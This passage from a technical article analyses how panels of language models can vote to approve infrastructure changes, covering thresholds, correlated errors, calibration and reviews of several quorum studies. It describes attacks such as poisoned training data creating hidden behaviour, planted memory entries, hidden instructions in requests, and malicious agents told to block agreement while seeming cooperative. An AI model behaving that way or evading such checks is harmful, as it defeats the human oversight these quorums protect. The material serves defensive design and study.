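Failure sets can also overlap, since models from different developers may run on the same cloud service. Suppose one member from each of the three families runs on the same service, making these three members a fourth failure set. The 4 of 7 rule still works because the service controls only three votes, but the family vote fails if the service is malicious and withholds them. Each small family then has one approval out of two, which isn't a majority, so only the large family can approve a good candidate.

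If instead both small families run entirely on the same service, that service and the developer of the large family together control all seven members, so no voting rule is safe, even with a trusted collector. The company has to move one of the small families elsewhere.

In *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation*, Hirt and Tschudi study a different problem: how several parties can compute a result together when some are corrupt. But they also find that lists of failure sets describe real requirements better than a threshold when the group is small. They warn that such a list can grow exponentially with the number of members, though this is hardly a problem for a federation of seven. Its list needs at most 35 sets, because no set needs to lie inside another, and a program can test a voting rule against all of them almost instantly.

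Making the list of failure sets complete is harder. If two separate causes could occur together, the designer has to add all the members affected by either one as another failure set, and there may then be no safe rule.

### What can corrupt several members at once

The simplest common cause is one model under several names. If three of the seven members call the same underlying model, whoever tampers with that model controls three votes. Members can also share a connection. If the company reaches all seven models through one service that forwards requests to the developers, that service can change every question and answer. The whole federation is then a failure set, so no threshold gives any protection.

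Poisoned data can affect models that have no developer or host in common. If an attacker plants material on websites that several developers use for training, their models may all learn the same unwanted behaviour, possibly one that appears only in particular circumstances. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers, including several from 2025 and 2026 on such hidden behaviour. Members that share a memory of past cases are also exposed to poisoning. Chu cites a 2025 study in which attackers planted entries in an agent's memory 98.2% of the time. According to Chu, a document that an agent reads during a routine search could also corrupt its memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later.

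A manipulated document in the request can mislead all the members at once without corrupting any of them. Lamport and colleagues noted a similar problem with sensors, where agreement among processors can ensure that they all use the same reading but not that the reading is correct. For important inputs, they recommend using several separate sensors and having every processor use all the readings. A federation can similarly collect important evidence from two sources and send both versions to every member, so that a discrepancy reveals the manipulation. Each member should also record with its vote the exact version of the evidence it read, in case an attacker sends different versions to different members.

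If all the evidence comes from one source, the designer needs a check outside the vote. He and Yu prove that no rule based only on signatures, identities and vote counts can guarantee that an accepted change is valid. A guarantee requires something more, such as a trusted program that checks the change, separately verified evidence, or a justified limit on how many members will wrongly approve it.

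If an attacker corrupts two members separately and then coordinates them, they still count as two malicious members, and f already allows for this. The danger increases when members can influence one another. Chu warns that one compromised agent can spread malicious instructions to others that trust its messages, until the whole network is compromised. Members that read each other's answers before voting may therefore belong in one failure set, even if they have nothing else in common, which is another reason to keep the first vote secret.

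Nobody seems to know how often these common causes occur. Chu calls the corrupted memory and the compromised network "production incidents" but describes only what could happen. Chu also finds that no benchmark in the survey measures attacks that build up across sessions or lie dormant in a model. Without data on frequency, a designer can't justify leaving a group off the list because its joint corruption seems unlikely. It is safer to list everything that two or more members share, including developers, hosts, forwarding services, signing keys, memories and sources of evidence, and to treat the members that share each item as a failure set unless there is a specific reason not to.

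## Allowing for malice and shared error in one threshold

The classical bounds on malicious members assume that every other member judges correctly. With language models, a rule that tolerates two malicious members can fail even without an attack, because members that follow the protocol can still approve a bad candidate together. This is what He and Yu call the *Honest Quorum Problem*, where an "honest" member follows the voting rules but may still judge wrongly.

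Such a vote produces a valid *certificate*, which is a set of at least q signed approvals from different members for the same candidate and evidence. All the signatures are genuine, so a gate that checks them will let the change through. He and Yu add that a change may be unsafe even if the members judge it correctly. If the company's policy doesn't mention backups, the members may rightly find that a change complies with it even though the change would delete the only backup.

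### Two allowances for honest members

He and Yu keep f as the limit on malicious members and add two numbers that describe the honest ones:

- **e** is the largest number of honest members that the designer expects to approve the same bad candidate.
- **u** is the largest number of honest votes that the designer expects to be unusable for a good candidate. A vote is unusable if the member rejects the candidate, abstains, times out or returns something that the collector can't match to the other approvals.

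Each number holds only at a stated confidence. The designer chooses a small probability δ and sets e to the smallest number for which the probability of more than e mistaken approvals is at most δ. The designer sets u in the same way, using a second probability, ε.

The choice of δ can change e a great deal. Suppose a federation has six honest members, and on 2% of bad requests a misleading document makes all six approve. On another 10%, two approve, and on the rest at most one does. With δ = 5%, e is 2, because more than two members approve on only 2% of bad requests. With δ = 1%, e is 6. As with the all-wrong rate, the designer has to count these cases directly.

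### Three conditions on the threshold

A bad candidate can collect up to f approvals from malicious members and e from honest ones. It falls short of the threshold if

q > f + e.

If several collectors count votes, any two quorums must still have an honest member in common:

2q − n > f.

This is the classical condition. It doesn't include e because an honest member signs an approval for only one of two conflicting requests, even if it misjudges both.

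A good candidate also has to be able to pass. There are at least n − f honest members, up to u of their votes may be unusable, and the malicious members may stay silent, so

q ≤ n − f − u.

Suppose a federation has seven members, with f = 1 and u = 1. A good candidate can count on only 7 − 1 − 1 = 5 approvals, so q can be at most 5. To prevent conflicting decisions, 2q − 7 must be greater than 1, so q must be at least 5. The threshold must therefore be 5 of 7, which stops bad candidates as long as e is at most 3.

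| e | Thresholds that work with one trusted collector | Thresholds that work with several collectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 to 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 or 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | None | None |

At e = 4, a bad candidate can get five approvals, so the threshold would have to be six. But a good candidate may get only five, so no threshold can stop every bad candidate and pass every good one, even if the collector is trusted.

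Combining the conditions gives the number of members that a federation needs:

n ≥ 2f + e + u + 1 and n ≥ 3f + 2u + 1.

With a trusted collector, only the requirement containing e applies. If there are several collectors, the federation may need two more members for each additional unusable vote, because each one lowers the highest possible threshold by one, which shrinks the overlap between two quorums by two. Basilic, an earlier fault-tolerant protocol that He and Yu cite, likewise needs two extra computers for each one that may crash or stay silent.

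For f = 1, u = 1 and e = 4, eight members are enough if six of them must agree. But the new member has to fail on different cases from the others. If it shares their mistake, e rises to 5 and the federation needs nine members, so adding similar models never makes it large enough.

### Counting mistaken members as malicious

A simpler approach is to treat every wrong member as malicious. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts an agent that follows the protocol but gives incorrect answers as Byzantine, on the grounds that other agents can't distinguish its mistakes from deliberate manipulation.

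He and Yu show that the classical formula then gives n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1. For f = 1 and e = 3, that is 13 members instead of seven. Part of the difference is that the larger federation, with its usual 9 of 13 rule, can also tolerate three unusable votes. If u is 3 in both cases, the separate conditions require ten members. The other three protect against honest members signing conflicting approvals, which honest members don't do.

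To use the smaller number, a designer needs to know only how many members might be malicious, not which ones. But a language model may answer differently if it receives the same question twice, and so cast conflicting votes. The program that holds each member's signing key should store every vote before sending it, and refuse to sign another for the same decision. Without this safeguard, a retry after a timeout could make an ordinary model equivocate, and the cruder formula would be safer.

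The program also has to recognise which requests conflict. In He and Yu's proof, two candidates conflict if they compete for the same position in the decision log. The requests to shut down the two copies of a database would conflict only if both data centres shared one log and the company gave both requests the same position. If each centre kept its own log, an honest member could sign both approvals without breaking any rule.

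### The limits of counting votes

To prove that vote counts alone can't guarantee a correct decision, He and Yu compare two cases that look identical to the collector. Suppose five of seven members approve a change after reading a network diagram. In one case, the diagram is accurate and the change is safe. In the other, an engineer rerouted the network yesterday, and the same change would expose the control system. The collector receives the same request, evidence and signed votes in both cases, so any rule that accepts the safe change also accepts the dangerous one, and only a rule that never accepts anything avoids the problem.

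The proof allows any pattern of mistakes, including one where all the members are always wrong. It therefore rules out a guarantee, but five approvals can still be strong evidence if tests show that members rarely make the same mistake. The threshold takes those test results into account through the estimate of e.

Adding copies of one model doesn't reduce the risk of an error they all share. If five of the seven members are copies, and all five misread a policy and accept the same 1% of bad requests, the federation will accept at least that 1% at a threshold of five votes, however many more copies the company adds.

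This minimum applies only if the copies always err together and have enough votes to meet the threshold. Under a 5 of 7 rule, four copies can't pass a bad request alone, but they can with one malicious member's vote. If all four make the same mistake on more than a fraction δ of bad requests, e is at least 4.

### When all members read the same evidence

A certificate counts only approvals based on the same evidence, so in a federation of seven with one malicious member, one false document could mislead all six honest members. In that case e = 6, and even unanimous approval doesn't rule out a bad candidate.

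He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, calculate the smallest number of separate faults that could mislead enough members to pass a bad candidate. Under a 3 of 5 rule, one fault is enough if three members rely on the same outdated monitoring feed. They prove that adding members without raising the threshold can't increase this number, because the same faults can still mislead the original quorum.

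The answer also depends on how far back the designer traces the evidence. Two members may use different services that both read from one database. A designer who stops at the services would count two possible points of failure instead of the one at the database. Overlooking a source makes the federation look safer than it is.

He and Yu simulated panels of three in which one source of evidence was false. Either all three members read that source, or only one did and the others read accurate sources.

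| Bad candidates accepted | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

These results follow largely from the assumptions. The simulated members had preset chances of believing false evidence and were not language models. He and Yu also left out mistakes shared by copies of the same model, so using different models could hardly have helped in the simulation. The simulation illustrates how shared evidence can defeat a vote, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen in practice.

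To find out, He and Yu prepared 120 tasks for real models but did not report results. In one task, an agent wants to delete a copy of a database. One monitoring tool wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, while network traffic and the database's status page show that it is in use. Each source contains enough information to reach the right decision by itself. Real sources often don't, so giving each member a different one could leave some members without a fact they need.

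It would also break the rule that members sign the same evidence. Sending every member all the sources avoids both problems, and an ordinary program can first compare the sources and send any contradiction to a person. If the sources are too varied for a program to compare, the designer should include some calibration cases with one false source, to test whether the members notice the contradiction or believe the document they read first.

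### Estimating e

To estimate e, the designer counts how many members wrongly approve each bad case in the calibration set. The count should include all seven members because nobody knows which one might be malicious. Under a 5 of 7 rule with f = 1, a malicious member needs at least four mistaken honest members to pass a bad request, so the designer needs to know how often four or more members approve the same bad case.

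Suppose none of 299 randomly drawn bad cases exceeds e = 3. If 1% of all bad cases did, the chance of seeing none in the sample would be 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495, and a higher rate would make that chance even smaller. The designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of bad cases exceed e = 3. The 1% is δ, the share of cases that may exceed e, while the 95% describes how reliable the sample is.

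| Largest acceptable share of cases that exceed e | Bad cases needed if none exceeds e |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001% | About 3 million |

If one case exceeds e, the designer needs 473 cases in total to support the 1% limit. He and Yu use the same kind of exact binomial calculation and warn that a few hundred examples can't justify a claim of one failure in a million.

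The calculation is valid only if the cases are a random sample of the bad requests the federation will face. Forty requests from one incident may all test the same weakness, and so provide little more information than one. The designer may set e to the highest count in the sample, unless they also used those cases to choose the panel.

The designer can estimate u in the same way, by counting unusable votes on 299 good cases. This limit may be harder to meet than e. Suppose each of six honest members independently fails to give a usable approval on 10% of good requests. Two or more then fail on 11% of requests, and a malicious member could block them all by staying silent. To reduce this to 1%, each member could fail on only about 2.7% of good requests. If each honest member instead wrongly approves 10% of bad requests independently, four or more do so on only 0.13% of them. A designer may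 therefore find the limit e easy to meet unless members share errors, but find u = 1 unrealistic.

He and Yu illustrate the method with invented figures for two panels of seven, both with f = 1. The panel of seven copies has e = 5 and u = 2, so q would have to be at least 7 to stop bad candidates and at most 4 to pass good ones. The mixed panel, which uses three model families, has e = 2 and u = 1, and a quorum of 5 works. Because the figures are invented, the example doesn't show that mixing families would reduce e by this much.

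### When an attacker chooses the case

A 1% limit on how often randomly drawn cases exceed e gives little protection against an attacker who can search for those cases. An attacker who submits 100 random bad requests, each with a 1% chance of exceeding e, has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. If the members are publicly available models, the attacker can test requests on the same models in private and send the company only one that fools them.

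He and Yu's formal definition of e is stricter than their method of estimating it. The definition requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no bad case in the domain gets more than e mistaken approvals, but their calculation concerns one case drawn at random. If 0.5% of bad cases exceed e, the estimate may look good, but a domain with 1,000 bad cases contains about five that could break the rule. He and Yu acknowledge that an average over ordinary requests doesn't protect against an attacker who selects the request.

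They suggest either finding a limit that holds for every possible request or raising f to include members that an attacker could influence. Random sampling can't establish such a limit. A company might get one by restricting the federation to a small set of standard changes and testing them all, but free-text requests and attached documents allow too many variations to test. Raising f also soon becomes impractical. With seven members and several collectors, f can be 2 only if u is 0, and e can then be at most 2.

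Tests with deliberate attacks can still show that e is too low. He and Yu recommend testing poisoned evidence, ambiguous policies, instructions hidden in a request and traps aimed at one model family. The designer should analyse these cases separately from the random sample, since their failure rate depends on the testers' skill. If a single hidden instruction makes five members vote as the attacker wants, the company needs a defence outside the vote, whatever the random sample showed.

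### Running a calibrated federation

Before the federation makes any decisions, its designer should write down the *domain*, meaning the kinds of requests the calibration covers. He and Yu's description of a domain includes the type of change, the format of the policies, the permitted sources of evidence, the tools and the exact model versions. The company then measures e and u for that domain, chooses q, and signs a record of the results with an expiry date.

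For each new request, the system would work as follows:

1. The gate checks that the request belongs to the domain, the record hasn't expired, and the models, tools and evidence sources match it. If any check fails, the federation doesn't decide, and the request goes to a person.
2. The collector sends every member the same request, policy and evidence, and each member votes without seeing the others' answers.
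3. Each member signs an approval, a rejection or an abstention, together with a digital fingerprint of the exact material it judged.
4. The gate checks the signatures and fingerprints, and lets the change through only if at least q members approved it. Otherwise it leaves things as they are or asks a person to decide.

The fingerprint ensures that all the approvals refer to the same text, but members may still interpret that text differently. He and Yu give the example of a storage permission that ends in a wildcard. One member might read it as covering only the files in a folder, while another includes all the subfolders. Both may approve the same words without agreeing on what the account can do. An ordinary program should first expand the wildcard into a full list of permissions.

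The domain check also needs to be an ordinary program, because otherwise one model would decide when the federation's guarantee applies. Such a program can refuse an unfamiliar type of change or an unapproved source. It can't recognise a false document from an approved source, so a request unlike anything in the calibration set may still pass.

He and Yu propose that the record typically expire after 30 days, but they present no data on how quickly errors change. A company whose models and requests rarely change might justify a longer limit, and one that rewrites its policies every week may need a shorter one.

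Some events should end the record's validity immediately. He and Yu list a new model or software version, a change to the tools or search sources, an audit that finds a bad approval, and response times or abilities that no longer meet the agreed level. A change to one member matters for the whole federation because the new version may share mistakes with the other members that the old one didn't. If the other six members haven't changed and the cases are still representative, the designer can keep their saved votes and test only the new version.

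Providers sometimes update a model without announcing it, so He and Yu recommend repeating a set of test cases continuously. A run of 59 bad cases has a 95% chance of detecting a rise to 5% in the share of cases exceeding e. But if the normal share is 0.5%, about a quarter of runs will raise a false alarm, so an alarm should suspend automatic approvals until a larger test confirms or rules out a change.

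A full recalibration with 299 good and 299 bad cases takes 4,186 votes from seven members, which is probably affordable. Finding the cases may be harder. If one request in 20 is bad, a company has to review nearly 6,000 randomly chosen requests to find 299 bad ones. A company that can't do this every month can accept a weaker limit, such as 5% with 59 bad cases, or use the federation for fewer kinds of change.

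When the record expires or the company withdraws it, He and Yu would either raise the threshold to n − f or send requests to people. For seven members with f = 1, the stricter rule requires 6 of 7 votes, so a bad candidate passes only if at least five honest members approve it. But after a model update, nobody knows how often that happens, because the old estimate of e no longer applies. The stricter rule also lets a malicious member block a good request if one honest vote is unusable. It may be acceptable for changes that an engineer can easily reverse, but a person or a separate program should check other changes until the company has tested the federation again.

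## What tests of model quorums have found

Five recent tests cover different parts of a federation's work, and in four of them the researchers tested a system they had designed themselves. Only one of the five tests involves a system that accepts a candidate by counting approvals from different developers' models. In the others, the researchers examined whether models can agree by negotiating, whether a method of combining scores can limit the harm from deliberately false scores, and whether extra models still help once a program checks the evidence.

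### Agreement by negotiation

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could agree on a number. Every agent in a group ran the same model, either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. Each started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on any one of these. In each round, an agent sent the others a number and a short justification, read theirs, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all the honest agents then had the same number and one of them had started with it.

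Even without malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 games succeeded. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller one in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of games and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might exist cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones, all running Qwen3-14B. The malicious agents had instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative, and even one made the success rate collapse. The honest agents usually ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number.

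The stopping rule alone doesn't explain this, because six votes out of nine end the game and there were eight honest agents. The wording of the prompt may be part of the cause. The first instruction to honest agents was that to win, "ALL agents must propose the SAME value". The real condition, which applied only to honest agents, came further down. An agent that followed the first instruction literally would have kept waiting for the malicious agent to agree.

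The task would be trivial for an ordinary program. Agents in the game could not send different messages to different recipients, so after one round they all had the same list of numbers. If each agent ran a program that picked the lowest number on the list, they would all agree immediately, although a malicious agent could make its own number the lowest. Language models negotiating in prose have no such rule. One may move towards the most common number while another moves towards the middle, and in the next round each reacts to what the others did. They also have to judge for themselves whether the group has finished.

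A federation with a collector avoids both problems, because a program counts the votes and a member that refuses to agree can deprive a good candidate of only one vote. The results are therefore a reason not to let members negotiate the outcome, but they aren't evidence against counting votes. The tests used two fairly small models from one developer and a single style of attack, and stronger models might negotiate better.

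### Combining scores when some judges lie

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a system that replaces negotiation with scoring. *Workers* answer a question separately, and *evaluators* score every answer. An evaluator gives each answer between 0 and 20 points on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or contains faulty logic. The system combines the evaluators' scores and returns the answer with the highest combined score.

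To limit the influence of malicious evaluators, DecentLLMs treats each evaluator's five scores as a point in five-dimensional space and finds the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. An extreme score moves this median no more than a moderate one in the same direction. In one example, eight honest evaluators gave the best answer an average of 88.8 points out of 100, and a malicious one gave it zero. The combined score was 88.2, whereas a plain average would have been 78.9.

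The evaluators were models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and the workers were up to nine smaller models from Google and Alibaba. Jo and Park simulated malicious workers by inserting advertisements and wrong numbers into their answers. Malicious evaluators gave full marks to these answers and zero to all the honest ones.

On the example question, Jo and Park kept the eight honest evaluators and added malicious ones. The system still chose a correct answer with six malicious evaluators, but with seven it chose the malicious worker's answer, even though honest evaluators were still in the majority. An ordinary median of the total scores would have kept two correct answers ahead, by 66 points to 39. The system's geometric median probably failed because the honest evaluators disagreed about individual criteria, so their pulls on the median partly cancelled out, while all seven malicious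 evaluators pulled it in exactly the same direction. A narrow honest majority may therefore not be enough when honest evaluators disagree.

Jo and Park also report that DecentLLMs answered 71% of 100 general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 64% for a two-thirds vote and 50% for a majority vote. They didn't run these votes, but assumed that one member proposes its answer and the others accept it if they rank it above their own. With nine workers, the worst answer that six members would accept is the fourth-ranked one, and the worst that five would accept is the fifth-ranked one. Jo and Park used these worst cases as the results of the two votes. The figures show that answers with higher scores are more often right, but not how well a real vote would do. Jo and Park also didn't test whether one of the evaluators, some of which were much stronger models than the workers, could have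 answered the questions better itself.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* describes a method without separate evaluators, called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC). Agents send their answers directly to one another, and each one decides which to trust:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores the answers it receives, ignoring any confidence that the senders claim.
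3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that the designer expects.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, writes a new answer or keeps the old one, and scores the result.

The agents repeat the last three steps for six rounds, so seven agents make 91 model calls per question. If an agent has at most F unreliable neighbours, every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring reliable answer. This does not guarantee that the kept answers are true, and the researchers acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them.

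One test compared SAC with CP-WBFT, an earlier method that relies on the confidence each agent reports. The malicious agents repeated a weak model's answers and claimed complete confidence. SAC ignores reported confidence, so this attack exploited CP-WBFT's main weakness but barely tested SAC's, which is that a persuasive wrong answer can earn a high score.

The tests below each used seven agents that could all communicate with each other. In the first two, four agents ran a stronger model, two ran a weaker one and one was malicious. In the third, four ran the stronger model and three were malicious.

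| Test | Average strong agent at the start | Final majority with CP-WBFT | Final majority with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 43% | 80% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% | 47.2% | 74.4% |
| HMMT 2025 (a mathematics contest), GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10% | 93.3% |

SAC clearly withstood this attack better than CP-WBFT. But in the contest, all four honest agents had solved every problem before they exchanged answers. A plain 4 of 7 vote on those first answers would have been right every time, using seven model calls per problem instead of 91. On MATH-500, the majority answer after SAC beat the average strong agent, but the researchers don't report a vote on the first answers, so the discussion may have contributed little to that gain. The honest agents in each test came from one developer, so the tests don't show how well SAC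 would work in a mixed federation.

### A mixed quorum for infrastructure changes

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* is the closest of these systems to a voting federation. It also has the most encouraging result, an unsafe approval rate of 0.3% in tests that He and Yu ran on their own cases. They used two large general-purpose models from different providers, a compact model and a locally run coding model, but they don't name any of them. Each change had two, four or seven reviewers, depending on how much damage it could do.

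| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules, no model | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Quorum using only the compact model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full mixed quorum | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Neither comparison with other models isolates the benefit of mixing models from different developers. In the single-model test, the model that proposed the change also reviewed it, so it may have repeated its original mistake. The single-family quorum used only the compact model, while the mixed quorum could also use two large ones, so some of the mixed quorum's advantage may come from stronger reviewers. A fairer test would compare the mixed quorum with the best large model reviewing a proposal it didn't write, and with a quorum of copies of that model.

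He and Yu also switched off parts of the system one at a time, which gives better evidence about what made it work. They describe these results as preliminary:

| Change to the full system | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| No weighting by confidence | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| No vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| No rule requiring different models and roles | 6.9% | 4.0% |
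| Generic instructions instead of specialist roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The specialist roles appear to matter at least as much as the mixture of models, although varying the prompts made little difference in Nitarach's mathematics contest. A role such as "backup reviewer" may help more because it directs the model to a particular hazard, whereas a prompt to work backwards only suggests another route to the same answer. If so, one strong model reviewing a change several times in different roles might provide much of the benefit, but He and Yu didn't test this.

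Their cases may also have been easier than real requests. They generated all 500 from templates for 12 kinds of change, such as deleting old backups or editing access policies. Of the 150 unsafe cases, 96 follow patterns from public incidents, but the resource names, logs and settings are invented. A program labelled a case unsafe if the change would break a stated condition, for example by deleting the only usable backup, and two authors checked the labels. The same team chose the hazards, labelled the cases and wrote the reviewers' instructions, so the test could not include a hazard that nobody on the team had thought of. The calibration cases probably came from the same templates as the test cases, so the system had been calibrated on similar problems.

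The sample was also small. He and Yu ran 120 unsafe test cases five times each, so a rate of 0.3% means about two wrong approvals in 600 trials. They give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.8%, but repeating a case gives little information about how the system would handle a new one. Even no wrong approvals in 120 independent cases would be consistent with a true rate of up to 2.5%.

To see what would happen if the reviewers shared more errors, He and Yu simulated different levels of error correlation. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with no correlation to 0.8% at 0.5, 2.6% at 0.75 and 8.4% at 1. Li and Hai measured an average latent correlation of about 0.6 between model families on other tasks. If that correlation also held here, the simulated rate of unsafe approvals would be between 0.8% and 2.6%, several times the headline rate.

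Reviews cost little for decisions of this kind, averaging about half a cent for low-risk changes and 8 cents for high-risk ones at the prices He and Yu used. With the reviewers' software already running, the median delay ranged from 1.45 seconds with two reviewers to 4.12 seconds with seven. He and Yu describe defences against instructions hidden in a request, but they report no tests of those defences or of quorums with malicious members. The 0.3% estimate therefore covers only honest mistakes.

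### When a program checks the evidence

*Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) abandons counting models. Its example is a database whose main copy stops responding. Promoting a backup restores the service if the main copy has crashed, but if a network fault has only cut it off, promotion leaves both copies accepting changes, which can corrupt the data. Five models that all read the same failed health check can't tell which has happened, however they vote.

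Their system therefore counts separate sources of evidence instead. For the database, these could be the health check, a direct connection to the hardware, and the record of which copy is currently in charge. The system works as follows:

1. A model proposes an action and submits a chain of reasoning from signed sensor readings, in a format that a program can check.
2. The program accepts the diagnosis only if enough valid chains support it without sharing any source.
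3. It starts from a list of every state the database might be in, and removes a state only if enough separate sources contradict it. The action must be safe in all the states that remain.
4. If no action passes, the program requests another reading or refers the case to a person.
5. When the change is about to take effect, a final check confirms that the authorisation is still valid and, where it matters, that the original problem still exists.

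He and Yu wrote 36 incidents to test this. The system's assumptions held in 31 of them, meaning its rules were correct and not too many sources were wrong. Nine of these 31 needed a repair, and 17 required the system to wait. In the other five of the 31, the proposed action would have broken no safety rule, but there was no good reason to take it.

The researchers compared one copy of Claude Sonnet, five copies of Claude Sonnet, and a mixed panel of three Claude models and two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran every incident once, then repeated the comparison five times.

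| | One Sonnet | Five Sonnets | Mixed panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run: correct outcomes when assumptions held | 31 of 31 | 31 of 31 | 31 of 31 |
| First run: model calls | 39 | 188 | 183 |
| First run: median time per incident | 6.3 s | 30.2 s | 52.9 s |
| Five repeats: needed repairs carried out | 43 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Five repeats: unsafe actions when assumptions failed | 11 of 25 | 20 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

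When the assumptions held, one model was as safe as either panel, with no unsafe action in any repeat. This follows almost directly from the design, because the program never counts how many agents agree, so adding agents can't change how safe an action is while the program's rules are correct. The test shows that a good check can make a panel unnecessary, but it doesn't compare one model's judgment with a vote. The single model also received all the monitoring data, while the panels appear to have divided it among their members.

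He and Yu compared a single proposer with a 3 of 5 majority without the evidence checks, but they used scripted software instead of language models. Each arrangement allowed six unsafe actions and all five unjustified ones. The scripted members had no differences in judgment that voting could draw on, so a panel of language models might have done better.

The final check was also important. In runs with live models but without this check, of the 17 actions that should have waited, 4 to 8 got through the other checks. Most of these involved missing authorisation, outdated approvals or two changes at once, which a model may be unable to detect from the evidence it receives.

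Strict checks can also block needed repairs. In an earlier pilot with five models and 40 incidents, He and Yu's program allowed no unsafe actions, compared with three when the models debated, but it blocked all 19 needed repairs. It rejected 140 of the models' 284 chains of reasoning, including 95 valid ones that it discarded only because the models that wrote them had cautiously voted to wait or gather more evidence. He and Yu then separated the check on the reasoning from the vote on the action, and let the system request further readings. In the later test, live models carried out four of the nine needed repairs without extra readings and all nine with them.

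In the repeated runs, the panels' only advantage was that they never missed a needed repair. The single model missed two, both in the same incident, involving a compromised certificate authority. Five agents are more likely than one to submit at least one complete chain of reasoning. However, the panels took four to six times as long, and the mixed panel did no better than five copies of Sonnet. He and Yu suggest that a small program could fill in missing steps more efficiently.

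The five remaining incidents were designed to break the system's assumptions. In one, the list of possible states left out the true one, and in another a rule was wrong. Others had too many false readings, or two sources that the system treated as separate although one fault could affect both. The program can't detect such defects, so it lets through any bad action that is consistent with its false assumptions. In 28 of 75 attempts, the system stayed safe only because the models themselves held back.

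A panel of five Sonnet agents led to an unsafe action in 80% of these attempts, compared with 44% for a single Sonnet agent. A likely reason is that the program needs only one sufficient set of proofs, so each extra agent adds another chance to supply it. In this respect the panel behaves like a federation with a 1 of 5 rule, where an agent that declines to act can't stop the others. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only five incidents.

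The system could make better use of that caution by also requiring three of the five models to vote for the action. Models that held back would then count against it, and a bad action could pass only if the program's assumptions failed and at least three models misjudged it. He and Yu didn't test this combination. It would probably block some needed repairs, as the pilot did when cautious votes overrode valid evidence, so a designer would have to measure how often it blocks bad actions and needed repairs before relying on it.
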